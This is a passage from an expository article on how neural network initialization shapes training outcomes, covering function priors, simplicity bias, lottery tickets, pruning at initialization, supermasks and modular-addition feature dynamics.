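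They also needed the posterior, but drawing random networks until one fits 10,000 images is infeasible. They instead used the fact that the outputs of very wide random networks on any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. Given the training labels, a formula gives the distribution of the test outputs, and they drew a million functions from it.

The two samples were very similar. The average test error was 1.61 percent for random sampling and 1.88 percent for training. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90 percent of each sample. Functions found in both made up 99.96 percent of the random draws and 97.70 percent of the training runs, and their two probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement with other optimizers, with convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, and with a network that classified film reviews.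 The lazy-regime formula matched training less well. The functions that appeared in ten million draws from it covered only 65.8 percent of the training runs.

This is good evidence for small tasks, but the agreement is less remarkable than a match among 10³⁰ functions suggests. Mistakes on different test images were nearly independent, so multiplying the error rates for individual images gives a fair estimate of how often a particular set of mistakes occurs. Two methods that tend to misclassify the same images will therefore also agree on the probabilities of whole functions. Mingard and colleagues could also compare only functions common enough to appear in a sample, and only on two-way classification with at most 100 test examples.

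Even where the match holds, it predicts only how often each function appears across runs, not which function a particular initialization will lead to.

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate how probable a whole trained network is, rather than just its answers to 100 images. They judge whether a random network is equivalent to the trained one by the expected difference between their output probabilities, rather than by training loss. They connect the result with minimum description length, the principle of preferring whatever takes the fewest bits to specify. An outcome with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits, so if random drawing would produce an equivalent network once in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ attempts, specifying its behavior takes about 1,000 bits on top of the initialization statistics. A large number of bits means that one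 can predict little about the network from those statistics alone.

### Changing the prior to see what training finds

A correlation between the prior and the results of training could have some other cause. A stronger test is to change the prior and see whether trained networks change with it. This is hard with ReLU networks, whose prior barely changes with the scale of the weights. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) instead used tanh neurons, for which large weights push a deep network past the edge of chaos. The networks had ten layers and the same seven inputs as before. The standard deviation of the starting weights, before scaling for layer width, ranged from 1 to 8.

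At scale 8 the preference for simplicity was weaker, but Mingard and colleagues estimated that the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average one. Random networks at this scale nevertheless mostly computed complex functions, because there are far more of them. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. If each has a probability of about 2⁻ᴷ, as at scale 1, the two factors cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely. If the probability falls only as 2^(−K/2), the total for level K grows as 2^(K/2), so a level 20 bits higher is about a thousand times as likely. Counting functions without weighting them by the prior would therefore give badly wrong predictions for networks at scale 1.

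Mingard and colleagues then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no training errors, and tested them on the other 64. On simple target functions, networks that started at scale 8 did much worse than those that started at scale 1. The scale 8 networks usually learned a function more complex than the target, while the scale 1 networks usually learned a simpler one. Both did badly on very complex targets. In one comparison with 100 training inputs and 10,000 runs from each scale, the functions learned from scale 1 all had a complexity of about 70 or less, and those from scale 8 were all at or above that level.

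They could also predict the complexity of the learned functions without training anything. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random training examples with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ. For m = 50, that is about 60 percent if ε is 0.01 and 0.5 percent if ε is 0.1. Multiplying this factor by the prior gives

P(K | data) ∝ P(K) · (1 − ε(K))ᵐ,

where P(K) is the prior probability of complexity K, and the factor for the data is an average over the five most accurate functions found at that complexity. The result closely followed the distribution from 1,000 training runs, for both scales and several targets.

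The calculation succeeds without accounting for how training works, so optimization trouble in chaotic networks is unlikely to explain the whole difference. However, computing ε requires the correct answer for all 128 inputs, so the formula can explain which functions training finds but cannot forecast the result on a problem whose answer is unknown. For images, Mingard and colleagues could not compute the data factor. They showed only that larger starting weights and more layers worsened accuracy on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, as a weaker simplicity preference would suggest. They also expect that much of the success of large language models comes from preferences that training adds.

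### The preference depends on the architecture

How strongly a random network favors simple functions depends on its activation function. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) measured the complexity of the functions computed by random networks of many designs, using compressibility and two measures of how rapidly the output varies with the input. Nearly all random ReLU networks computed simple functions, at any depth and weight scale. With tanh, sine or bell-shaped activation functions, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight scale.

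Skip connections kept complexity low whichever type of neuron the network used, and layer normalization, which rescales a layer's activity to a standard size, removed the influence of weight scale. Multiplying internal signals together, as attention layers do, raised complexity. Width had no effect. Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference between slow and fast variation. Gradient descent could train it, but it was practically useless on new data. Random transformers of the GPT-2 design favored compressible sequences, and the choice of neuron type shifted that preference too.

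These differences carried over to trained networks. Teney and colleagues trained networks to classify lists of integers by the remainder of their sum, and made the task harder by making the answer alternate faster. ReLU networks learned the slow version, but on faster versions they could fit the training examples perfectly and still failed on new ones. Some networks with other types of neurons solved every version when the neurons' inputs were multiplied by the right constant, which had to be larger for faster versions. Not every type of neuron succeeded, so matching a network's preferred complexity to the task's helps but isn't enough.

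In another test, the training images showed a digit and a colored band, and either one was enough to identify the right answer. Networks that favored simple functions before training relied on the color, while those with an intermediate preference learned the digit best. In this test, the initialization statistics predicted which cue a network would use, which is more specific than predicting its accuracy.

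An earlier study of networks trained to reproduce single images had concluded that a simple start causes a simple result. Teney and colleagues tested this by starting a network of a simplicity-favoring design from weights that computed a complex function, and training still did not lead to a complex solution. They argue that the architecture influences both the random network and the trained one, so the first can predict the second without causing it. The multiplier in their experiments fits this explanation because it is part of the architecture and stays in place throughout training, whereas training can overwrite the scale of the starting weights.

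### When an untrained network gives everything the same label

The function prior's effect can also be seen in a single untrained classifier. Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023) showed in *Initial Guessing Bias* that many two-class network designs with random weights assign nearly all inputs to the same class, rather than about half to each. They gave photographs of dogs and cats to untrained two-layer convolutional networks. Networks with tanh neurons and average pooling, which averages neighboring values, most often split the images evenly. Networks with ReLU neurons and max pooling, which keeps only the largest neighboring value, most often labeled close to 0 or 100 percent of the images "dog".

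The cause is that ReLU outputs are never negative. Take a wide network with one hidden ReLU layer and random noise as input, and suppose each neuron's input sum has mean 0 and variance 1. The neuron's output then has mean 0.40 and variance 0.34 over inputs. The output layer gives every neuron a random weight for each of two classes. The gap between the two class scores has a constant part, which comes from the neurons' average outputs, and a part that varies with the input. The constant part is typically 0.40/√0.34, or about 0.68, standard deviations of the varying part, and a gap of that size sends about 75 percent of inputs to one class. Tanh outputs average zero on such inputs, so no constant gap arises. More layers widen an existing gap, and max pooling can create one by itself.

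The strength of the bias follows from the initialization statistics, but the favored class depends on which weights are drawn. Averaged over many draws, each class gets half of the inputs, so theories that average over the weights first will miss the bias. Making the network wider does not remove it. Running a particular network on some data before training shows which class it favors.

That knowledge is useful mainly for the early part of training, which is when Francazi and colleagues say the bias affects learning. The number of steps the bias lasts varies between networks, but on a balanced training set it must be gone by the time the classifier has fitted the data, because the classifier can't then be putting most of the examples in one class. In the lazy regime the bias should usually disappear much sooner, because an error shared by all inputs tends to be a pattern with a large eigenvalue.

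### How long training remembers the scale of the starting weights

Das and colleagues asked when the starting scale stops mattering. The networks whose accuracy fell from 85.0 to 58.6 percent under plain SGD were ResNet-9s, nine-layer image classifiers with skip connections, trained on CIFAR-10. The full comparison covered 6,250 networks, with ten seeds for each combination of 25 scales from 0.1 to 2.5, five optimizers and five batch sizes. Das and colleagues define memory as the best average accuracy at any scale minus the worst.

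| Training method | Spread, batches of 16 | Spread, batches of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD, learning rate 0.001 | 22.8 points | 26.5 points |
| Plain SGD, learning rate 0.01 | 9.7 | 23.8 |
| Plain SGD, learning rate 0.1 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, strong weight penalty | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 1.6 | 4.3 |

Some of the spreads for higher learning rates come from a single run per scale. Adam is a widely used optimizer that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Two related methods, AdamW and Muon, had spreads of 4.7 and 4.0 points with batches of 128. Training plain SGD for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 left the spread almost unchanged. The standard tuned recipe combined a learning rate of 0.1 with momentum (which carries part of each step over to the next), weight decay and altered copies of the images. With batches of 128, it reached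 94.2 percent from both scale 0.1 and scale 2.5. Das and colleagues tested that recipe only at these two extremes.

To explain the pattern, they replaced the number of passes with three "clocks", each of which adds up a different influence over all training steps. Here η is the learning rate at each step, b the batch size and λ the strength of the penalty on large weights:

- SGD clock: (1/b) Σ η²
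- Weight-penalty clock: λ Σ η
- Adaptive clock, for Adam and similar methods: Σ η

A network with two weights, u and v, shows how training can preserve a quantity set at initialization. Its output is the product uv, and g is the slope of the loss with respect to that output. Under gradient descent with infinitely small steps, u changes at the rate −gv and v at the rate −gu. Both u² and v² then change at the rate −2guv, so D = u² − v² keeps its initial value throughout training. If the target output is 2, a network with D = 0 fits it exactly by ending at u = v = 1.41, and one with D = 3 does so by ending at u = 2 and v = 1.

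Real training breaks this conservation in several ways. A step of size η multiplies D by 1 − η²g², so D shrinks in proportion to the square of the learning rate. Smaller batches make g noisier, which is why the SGD clock divides by b. A weight penalty multiplies D by exp(−2λ Σ η). Adam rescales the steps for u and v separately, so their effects on D no longer cancel, and D changes in proportion to η, which is much faster than η² because η is far below 1.

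The clocks agree fairly well with the experiments. With batches of 128, 300 passes through the 40,000 training images take 93,750 steps. At a learning rate of 0.001, ignoring its gradual decrease, the SGD clock reaches only 0.0007. Even after 5,000 passes it reaches only 0.012, which fits the lack of improvement. With batches of 16 and a learning rate of 0.01, it reaches 4.7, and the spread is less than half what it is at a learning rate of 0.001. For the weight penalty, λ = 0.001 gives a clock value of 0.94 and a spread of 17.4 points, while λ = 0.005 gives 4.7 and 0.9 points. In the two-weight network, these clock values would leave 15 percent and less than 0.01 percent of D. The adaptive clock for Adam, with batches of 128, is already at about 94. Das and colleagues proved the rules only for simple linear networks and used them to organize the results for real networks, which were all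 ResNets on CIFAR-10.

They interpret the spread as a sign that the random network's preferences survive training. The networks also used BatchNorm, which complicates this interpretation. BatchNorm rescales each neuron's sums to a standard size, so multiplying the weights before it by 25 leaves the output essentially unchanged. But the gradient becomes 25 times smaller, and since the weights are 25 times larger, the relative change in the weights at each step of plain SGD is 625 times smaller. The networks at scales 0.1 and 2.5 therefore had nearly the same function prior and differed mainly in how fast they could learn. If training sampled functions in proportion to that prior, their accuracies should have been close, but they were 26 points apart.

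This limits what we can conclude from the agreement that Mingard and colleagues found. The prior may well explain why networks generalize at all, since even 58.6 percent is far above the 10 percent expected from guessing among ten classes, but it does not settle how well they generalize. The later image experiments by Mingard and colleagues also used SGD with a learning rate of 0.001 and stopped at the first perfect score on the training set. Das and colleagues found that starting scale had the most lasting effect under similarly slow training, so the effect of scale that Mingard and colleagues saw may not carry over to standard training recipes.

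The spread compares accuracies averaged over seeds, so it measures the lasting effect of the initial scale but not of the particular random draw. Under plain SGD with batches of 128, the standard deviation of accuracy across seeds was 0.3 to 0.7 points at the two extreme scales, compared with a difference of 26.5 points between scales. But networks with similar accuracy can still disagree on individual images, as Jordan's classifiers did. A training recipe can therefore remove the effect of scale on average accuracy without reducing those disagreements.

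## Pruning experiments and lottery tickets

The best-known evidence that a network's particular initial weights matter comes from pruning, which means permanently setting some weights to zero. Engineers can often prune 90 percent of a trained network's weights and, after a little more training, lose no accuracy. Networks that sparse usually learn badly when trained from scratch. But in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) found some that learn as well as the whole network, provided each remaining weight starts at the same initial value it had in the whole network. They called these winning tickets.

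Let θ0 be the starting weights and m a mask with a 1 for each weight to keep and a 0 for each weight to remove. According to the lottery ticket hypothesis, a large, randomly initialized network has a mask with few 1s such that the network m ⊙ θ0 (each weight multiplied by its mask entry), trained on its own, matches or exceeds the full network's test accuracy in no more training steps. The hypothesis could be true even if no one could find this mask by examining θ0.

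### How to find a ticket

Frankle and Carbin find the mask by iterative magnitude pruning:

1. Draw the starting weights and save a copy.
2. Train the network to the end.
3. Remove the 20 percent of the remaining weights that are now closest to zero.
4. Set the surviving weights back to their saved starting values.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the network is sparse enough.

Here is one round for a network with five weights.

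| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.30 | −0.40 | 0.05 |
| After training | 0.60 | −0.70 | 0.02 | −0.50 | 0.30 |
| Next start | 0.50 | −0.10 | removed | −0.40 | 0.05 |

The procedure removes weight 3, although weights 2 and 5 started closer to zero, because it chooses weights by their magnitude after training. Applying the mask to the initial weights therefore introduces information from the trained network.

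Every round keeps 80 percent of what was left, so n rounds keep a fraction 0.8ⁿ. Starting from 1,000 weights:

| Rounds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights left | 1,000 | 800 | 640 | 512 | 328 | 107 | 35 | 12 |

Getting down to 35 weights takes 15 complete training runs, and training the ticket takes another.

### The evidence that a ticket needs its own starting weights

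Frankle and Carbin's simplest case was a fully connected network with 266,000 weights that classified handwritten digits. When pruned to 21 percent of its weights, the network reached its lowest validation loss (the loss on held-out examples) 38 percent sooner than the full network. When pruned to 3.6 percent, it trained about as fast as the full network and was about as accurate.

As a control, they kept each mask but drew new starting weights from the same distribution. With 21 percent of the weights left, the ticket learned 2.5 times as fast as this control and was half a percentage point more accurate. The control began to lose accuracy at about that size, whereas the ticket did not until only 2.9 percent of the weights were left.

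They also tried random masks of the same size. On the digits, random masks did worse than ticket masks with new starting weights, perhaps because the ticket masks had dropped the blank pixels at the edges of the images. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, random masks and ticket masks with new starting weights did not differ significantly.

The ticket depends on which initial value each weight has. In most layers the surviving weights started out larger than average, but drawing fresh weights from the survivors' own distribution helped very little. The original weights were not already close to their trained values either, because weights in the ticket moved further during training than the others did.

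The starting weights don't have to be exact, however. Frankle and Carbin added noise half as large as the standard deviation of the starting weights, and accuracy barely changed. Even with noise three times the standard deviation, tickets did better than the same masks with newly drawn weights. Jordan found much greater sensitivity to small changes, but measured it in individual answers rather than overall accuracy.

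Frankle and Carbin also made one direct attempt to predict a ticket. Since small starting weights tended to stay small and get pruned, they removed the smallest weights before training. The resulting networks did even worse than ticket masks with fresh weights, so the pattern seen in the starting weights of finished tickets did not help to choose a ticket in advance.

Frankle and Carbin conjectured that ordinary training succeeds by finding and training a well-initialized part of the network, but they did not test this. When a subnetwork, or "ticket", learns well on its own, that shows it could have learned the task, but not that the whole network relied on it.

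### Why larger networks needed rewinding

In their original experiments, Frankle and Carbin found no winning tickets in two deeper image classifiers, VGG-19 and ResNet-18, at the standard learning rate of 0.1. New random weights worked as well as the original ones. They did find tickets when they lowered the learning rate or raised it gradually at the start of training (warmup).

*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) made the comparison more systematic. The table gives test accuracy in percent, on digits for LeNet and on CIFAR-10 images for the other networks.

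| Network | Weights left | Whole network | Ticket | Same mask, fresh weights | Random mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 3.5% | 98.3 | 98.2 | 97.5 | 96.7 |
| ResNet-20, learning rate 0.01 | 8.6% | 88.8 | 89.0 | 84.7 | 85.7 |
| ResNet-20, learning rate 0.1 | 16.8% | 91.7 | 88.5 | 88.8 | 88.6 |
| VGG-16, learning rate 0.1 | 1.5% | 93.7 | 90.9 | 91.0 | 89.4 |

At the low learning rate, using the original starting weights raised ResNet-20's accuracy by more than 4 points. At the standard rate, they gave no benefit, even though the network kept twice as many weights. Low learning rates also preserved the effect of starting scale in Das and colleagues' experiments. The mask still raised VGG-16's accuracy by about 1.5 points, but the gain was just as large with fresh weights. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, a pruned ResNet-50 scored 73.7 percent with its original starting weights and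 73.4 percent with fresh ones, well below the whole network's 76.1 percent.

Rewinding fixes this by resetting the surviving weights to their values from shortly after training began, instead of their initial values. In *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019), a ResNet-50 rewound to a point 4.4 percent of the way through training lost no accuracy on ImageNet with 70 percent of its weights removed. Tickets rewound to the start lost accuracy. Rewinding starts to work at about the point in training from which copies of a ticket, trained on different data orders, end up with almost no loss barrier between them.

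A network learns a lot in the first few percent of training. *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (Frankle, Schwab and Morcos, 2020) followed a ResNet-20 whose tickets matched the whole network when rewound to step 500 or later. By step 400, the network already classified 55 percent of test images correctly, compared with 91.5 percent at the end of training. Its tickets therefore start from weights already trained to do a good part of the task.

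They then tested what those 500 steps had contributed. Combining the signs of the weights from step 500 with their sizes from initialization gave no benefit over the starting weights. Combining the sizes from step 500 with the original signs recovered part of the benefit. Shuffling the step-500 weights within each layer removed the benefit, so we can't reproduce the improved state by drawing new weights from a better distribution.

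The training data mattered too. Training on random labels for up to ten passes through the images did not help. Learning to recognize how an image had been rotated, which requires no category labels, could give a similar benefit to ordinary training but took far longer. So for networks like these, the mask and the weights of the ticket both depend on data, because the mask comes from the end of training and the weights come from early in training.

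*Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets* (2021) reports that later work confirmed that tickets at initialization are hard to find on more difficult tasks. Frankle's doctoral thesis, also titled *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, makes the narrower claim that trainable sparse networks exist from an early point in training. The original claim about initialization is still well supported in small networks and at low learning rates.

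### Giving an old mask a new draw

If a mask works only with its own starting weights, one reason could be that neurons with the same role occupy different positions in each network. Suppose that in network A, neuron 1 learns to detect edges and neuron 2 learns to detect colors, and the mask keeps the connections that each one uses. In network B, which is initialized differently, the roles may be reversed. A's mask would then remove the wrong connections from both neurons. Swapping the two neurons' entries in the mask would fix this.

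In *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by training two unpruned networks, A and B, from different random initializations. They reordered A's neurons so that their activity matched B's as closely as possible, then applied the same reordering to A's mask and used the reordered mask to train a sparse version of B. The table shows test accuracy in percent with 90 percent of the weights removed. Training lasted 200 passes through the data on CIFAR-10 and 80 on ImageNet.

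| Network and rewinding point | A's mask on A | A's mask on B | Reordered mask on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10, start | 89.5 | 88.5 | 88.6 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10, pass 25 | 91.4 | 88.8 | 90.0 |
| ResNet-20 widened 16 times, CIFAR-10, start | 95.6 | 95.4 | 95.6 |
| ResNet-20 widened 16 times, CIFAR-10, pass 25 | 96.2 | 95.7 | 96.1 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, pass 25 | 70.7 | 64.8 | 66.4 |

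With rewinding, reordering recovered a little under half of the lost accuracy in the standard ResNet-20 and most of it in the wide one, which had lost only half a point. On ImageNet it recovered about a quarter. Adnan and colleagues suspect that inaccurate matching explains much of the remaining gap, because their method finds only an approximate reordering and works better in wide networks. Without rewinding, when training began from the initial weights, reordering gained 0.1 points in the standard network.

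These results suggest that different draws of the initial weights lead to partly the same sparse structure, and that the draw determines each neuron's place in it. That fits the theory of wide networks with changing features, in which the starting statistics determine the mix of neurons but not their positions. The results don't provide a forecast, because the main method trains both networks to the end before matching them. Adnan and colleagues could also match A to an earlier stage of B's training, but that still requires some training of B.

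They also measured how much the trained networks differed. Five runs of one ResNet-20 ticket, with the same mask and weights but different data orders, disagreed with each other on about 3.5 percent of test images. Five networks started from different initial draws, with suitably reordered masks, disagreed on 10.7 percent. A ticket therefore determines many of a network's individual answers as well as its average accuracy. But we can't attribute the agreement to the initial draw alone, because the shared mask came from a trained network. The shared weights had probably had some training too, since the ticket's accuracy of 91.2 percent matches that of the rewound tickets in the table.

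Masks can transfer between architectures to some extent. *The Elastic Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2021) describes transferring tickets from shallower ResNets to a 32-layer one. Tickets from a 20-layer network worked better than those from a 14-layer network.

### How much of a mask is just the sparsity of each layer

A mask also determines how many weights each layer keeps, and that number may matter more than which weights are kept. The first convolutional layer of VGG-19 has 1,728 weights, and the last has 2.35 million. If pruning kept 2 percent of every layer, the first layer would have 35 weights left, too few for each of its 64 filters (small pattern detectors) to keep even one. Pruning all the layers together by weight size avoids this because it can remove a larger share of the weights from the large layers.

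Kuhn, Weyrauch and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, separated these effects. They pruned three kinds of image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 20 rounds, down to about 1.2 percent of the weights. They compared ordinary versions with Bayesian ones, in which each weight is a probability distribution with a mean and a spread rather than a single number. They either drew fresh starting weights or shuffled the mask in one of three ways: across the whole network, with equal sparsity in every layer, or within each layer, so that each kept as many weights as before the shuffle.

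In ResNet-18 and VGG-11, the original ticket performed best, but fresh weights and within-layer shuffling both came close. The other two kinds of shuffling removed the ticket's advantage. Most of the benefit in these networks therefore came from how many weights each layer kept. The exact connections also mattered a little, since fresh weights did slightly better than within-layer shuffling.

By contrast, changing either the mask or the starting weights of the small vision transformer, ViT-tiny, caused a large loss of accuracy, and keeping the layer sparsities didn't help. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks are inherently suited to images in a way that transformers aren't. But they tested only one small dataset, and people usually pretrain vision transformers on much larger ones. The error bars also come from evaluating the same trained model repeatedly, so they don't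 measure how much the results would vary across training runs.

In another test, the surviving weights kept their trained values after each pruning round, and only the learning-rate schedule restarted. In the ordinary versions of all three networks, this gave higher accuracy than resetting the weights to their initial values. So even where a transformer ticket clearly depends on its initial values, those values are not the best ones available.

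### Finding useful functions in untrained weights

Some masks, called supermasks, raise a network's accuracy well above chance without any training of the weights. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) applied masks from trained networks to the original random weights. With the best of these masks, the untrained networks classified 86 percent of handwritten digits and 41 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Their explanation is that pruning acts like further training when it sets to zero a weight that training was already pushing toward zero.

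One can also train the mask. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, gave every weight a score and used only the highest-scoring weights in each layer. Gradient descent updated the scores but left the weights at their initial values. In a randomly weighted Wide ResNet-50, they found a subnetwork that matched the ImageNet accuracy of a smaller, normally trained ResNet-34.

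The mask produces a classifier by selecting a subset of the network's random weights. Choosing which 30 percent of a million weights to keep takes about 880,000 bits of information, all of which comes from the training data, so the network could not classify photographs before training.

Mathematicians have proved that a large enough set of random weights nearly always contains a subset whose sum is close to a desired connection strength. Suppose we want a strength of 0.40 and have five random weights: 0.62, −0.41, 0.17, 0.88 and −0.23. Keeping only 0.62 and −0.23 gives 0.39. Five weights have 32 possible subsets, and each extra weight doubles that number. Twenty weights have about a million, so some subset will almost certainly come very close to any moderate target. An extra layer lets a network add up random weights in this way.

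Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020) showed in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* that a sufficiently large random ReLU network contains, with high probability, a subnetwork that approximates any given smaller target network with bounded weights. Pensia, Rajput and colleagues (2020) reduced the required size in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*. Their random network is twice as deep as the target and wider by a factor that grows only logarithmically with the target's size and the required precision.

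These strong lottery ticket theorems give almost no information about what training will produce. They hold for nearly every random initialization and for every target network of the right size, including networks that misclassify every image. If an initialization contains good approximations to all of these functions, we can't use their presence to predict which one gradient descent will learn.

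Experiments on random transformers give training less freedom than an unrestricted pruning mask does. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze a transformer's internal layers at their initial values and trained only the embeddings, which turn tokens and their positions into lists of numbers, and the output layer, which turns the final numbers back into tokens. Training could change how the input was encoded and how the result was read, but not the computation in between.

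These models learned to do modular arithmetic (addition that wraps around, as on a clock), add multi-digit numbers, match parentheses, and look up an item seen earlier in the input. They could also produce text with some correct grammar, but fully trained models were much better at language modeling and at memorizing arbitrary facts. The experiment shows that random layers can carry out operations that researchers might otherwise attribute entirely to training. A fully trained transformer may not use those same operations, because ordinary training can replace them.

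### Putting trained layers back to their starting values

Undoing the training of one layer in a trained network can reveal traces of the network's random initialization. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, reset a single layer to its initial values, left the other layers as they were and measured accuracy without further training. For comparison, they gave the layer new random weights from the same distribution.

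In a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, replacing any layer's trained weights with newly drawn random ones reduced accuracy to chance. Resetting a layer to its initial weights was equally harmful in the first layer but did almost no damage in the others. Both sets of replacement weights came from the same distribution, so the difference must come from the particular draw. During training, the rest of the network had adapted to those initial weights and could still use them afterward.

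How far a layer had moved from its starting values did not clearly predict whether it would survive being reset to them. Wider networks had more resilient layers, while harder tasks made layers more sensitive. The sensitive layers were the early ones in VGG networks but were spread throughout ResNets. Many residual blocks (groups of layers with a skip connection around them) in ResNets survived even fresh random weights, probably because most of the signal went through the skip connection. A layer's survival after a reset is therefore not evidence that its particular starting values matter unless the layer fails with fresh random weights.

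Zhang and colleagues also trained ResNets with most of the residual blocks either frozen at their starting values or removed. The table shows test error in percent.

| Network and task | Trained normally | One block reset, average | Blocks frozen from the start | Blocks removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 8.4 | 9.8 | 11.7 | 9.2 |
| ResNet-152, CIFAR-10 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
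| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 34.7 | 38.5 | 44.4 | 41.5 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 31.7 | 32.4 | 35.8 | 41.5 |

On CIFAR-10, the random blocks were no better than having no blocks. On ImageNet, they helped the deeper network by almost 6 points and hurt the shallower one by almost 3. Whether random layers help therefore depends on the architecture and the task.

Layers that survived being reset one at a time generally did not survive being reset together, although with careful grouping up to about half of them could be reset at once. Most of the experiments also left out batch normalization and weight decay, which are common in practice. When Zhang and colleagues trained a VGG-16 with batch normalization, resetting any layer harmed the network. They could usually tell from the architecture which layers would be resilient, but that prediction relies on the initialization statistics, not on the particular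 weights drawn.

### Scoring weights before training

Predicting a winning ticket from initialization requires choosing the mask without training the network. Several methods try to do this by scoring each initial weight and removing those with the lowest scores.

SNIP, from Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), estimates how much the loss would change if a weight were removed. It scores each weight w as |w · g|, where g is the slope of the loss with respect to w. A weight of 0.5 with slope 0.02 scores 0.01, while a weight of 0.1 with slope 0.3 scores 0.03, so SNIP would keep the smaller weight. SNIP needs only a small batch of labeled examples. GraSP, from Wang, Zhang and Grosse (2020), instead estimates how removing a weight would change the size of the gradient, with the aim of preserving the network's ability to learn.

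SynFlow, from Tanaka, Kunin and colleagues (2020), uses no data, so it would give a network the same mask whether the task was telling dogs from cats or recognizing handwritten digits. It makes all the weights positive and sends an input of all ones through the network. A weight's score is the total strength of the paths that run through it, where a path's strength is the product of its weights. For example, a path with weights 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4 adds 0.04 to the score of each. SynFlow removes the lowest-scoring weights in many small rounds, which prevents it from cutting off a whole layer.

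Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) compared these three methods in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*. All of them beat random pruning, but none matched the accuracy of pruning by weight size after training.

Randomly shuffling the positions of the kept weights within each layer left these methods' accuracy the same or improved it, and so did drawing new starting weights. If SNIP had identified especially promising weights, either change should have lowered accuracy. The methods' contribution was a good choice of how many weights to keep in each layer, which does not depend on the individual weights. Kuhn and colleagues' ResNet and VGG tickets also got most of their benefit from layer sparsity, but they still did somewhat better than their shuffled versions.

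Researchers have also summed such scores over a whole untrained network to rank architectures, which could spare them from training every candidate. Abdelfattah, Mehrotra and colleagues (2021) found in *Zero-Cost Proxies for Lightweight NAS* that, on one standard benchmark of small image classifiers, the SynFlow ranking had a correlation of 0.82 with the ranking by final accuracy, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

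That is a strong result for a score computed before training, but *A Deeper Look at Zero-Cost Proxies for Lightweight NAS* (White, Khodak and colleagues, 2022) showed that counting a network's weights or arithmetic operations is competitive with these scores. Larger networks tend to be more accurate and to score higher. A useful score must therefore predict accuracy better than these counts do, on more than one benchmark.

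A score's success at ranking architectures is also no evidence that it can rank draws of the initial weights. Suppose three architectures reach average accuracies of 70, 80 and 90 percent, and accuracy varies by 0.2 points between draws of the same architecture. A score that only measures size can rank the three architectures perfectly, but it gives every draw of an architecture the same value. To test whether a score can identify the better draws, researchers would have to fix the architecture, score many draws, and train each one with several data orders.

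## Small networks whose final features can be read from their starting weights

In a few very small networks, researchers know in advance which features training can produce, so they can look for early versions of each feature in the starting weights and check which ones survive. The best-studied task is modular addition, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. On a 23-hour clock, 15 + 12 = 4.

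### A neuron as a mixture of waves

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer network of 512 neurons to add numbers modulo 23. Each neuron has 23 input weights, one for each number, and 23 output weights, one for each possible answer. To compute x + y, each neuron adds its input weights for x and y and applies the ReLU. It then multiplies the result by each output weight and adds each product to the corresponding answer's score. The network's answer is the one with the highest total score.

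Any list of 23 numbers is the sum of a constant and 11 cosine waves, where the wave of frequency k completes k cycles over the list. A neuron's input weights θ and output weights ξ are therefore

θ[j] = α₀ + Σ αₖ cos(2πkj/23 + φₖ)

ξ[j] = β₀ + Σ βₖ cos(2πkj/23 + ψₖ),

where αₖ and βₖ are the magnitudes of the waves and φₖ and ψₖ are their phases, meaning how far each wave is shifted. Random starting weights contain all 11 frequencies. After training, each neuron's weights are almost a pure wave of a single frequency, the same one in its input and output weights, and the output phase is twice the input phase.

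The doubling makes sense if we replace the ReLU with squaring. Squaring the sum of two cosines, one for x and one for y, produces a wave in x + y with phase 2φ. Output weights with phase 2φ line up with that wave, so the neuron's contribution favors the right answer.

### Which frequency takes over a neuron

He, Wang and colleagues define a frequency's misalignment D as the angle between 2φ and ψ, so D lies between 0° and 180°. While all the weights are small, each frequency in a neuron changes as follows, with p = 23:

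dα/dt = 2p αβ cos D

dβ/dt = p α² cos D

dD/dt = −p (4β + α²/β) sin D

The misalignment D always shrinks toward zero. The magnitudes grow when D is below 90° and shrink when it is above. Growth speeds up as the magnitudes increase, so small early differences between them become large.

None of these equations contains the magnitude of another frequency or the weights of another neuron. At this stage the network gives every answer a probability of about 1/23, whatever the input, so the neurons hardly affect each other's training. Each frequency grows independently, and the fastest one comes to dominate the neuron.

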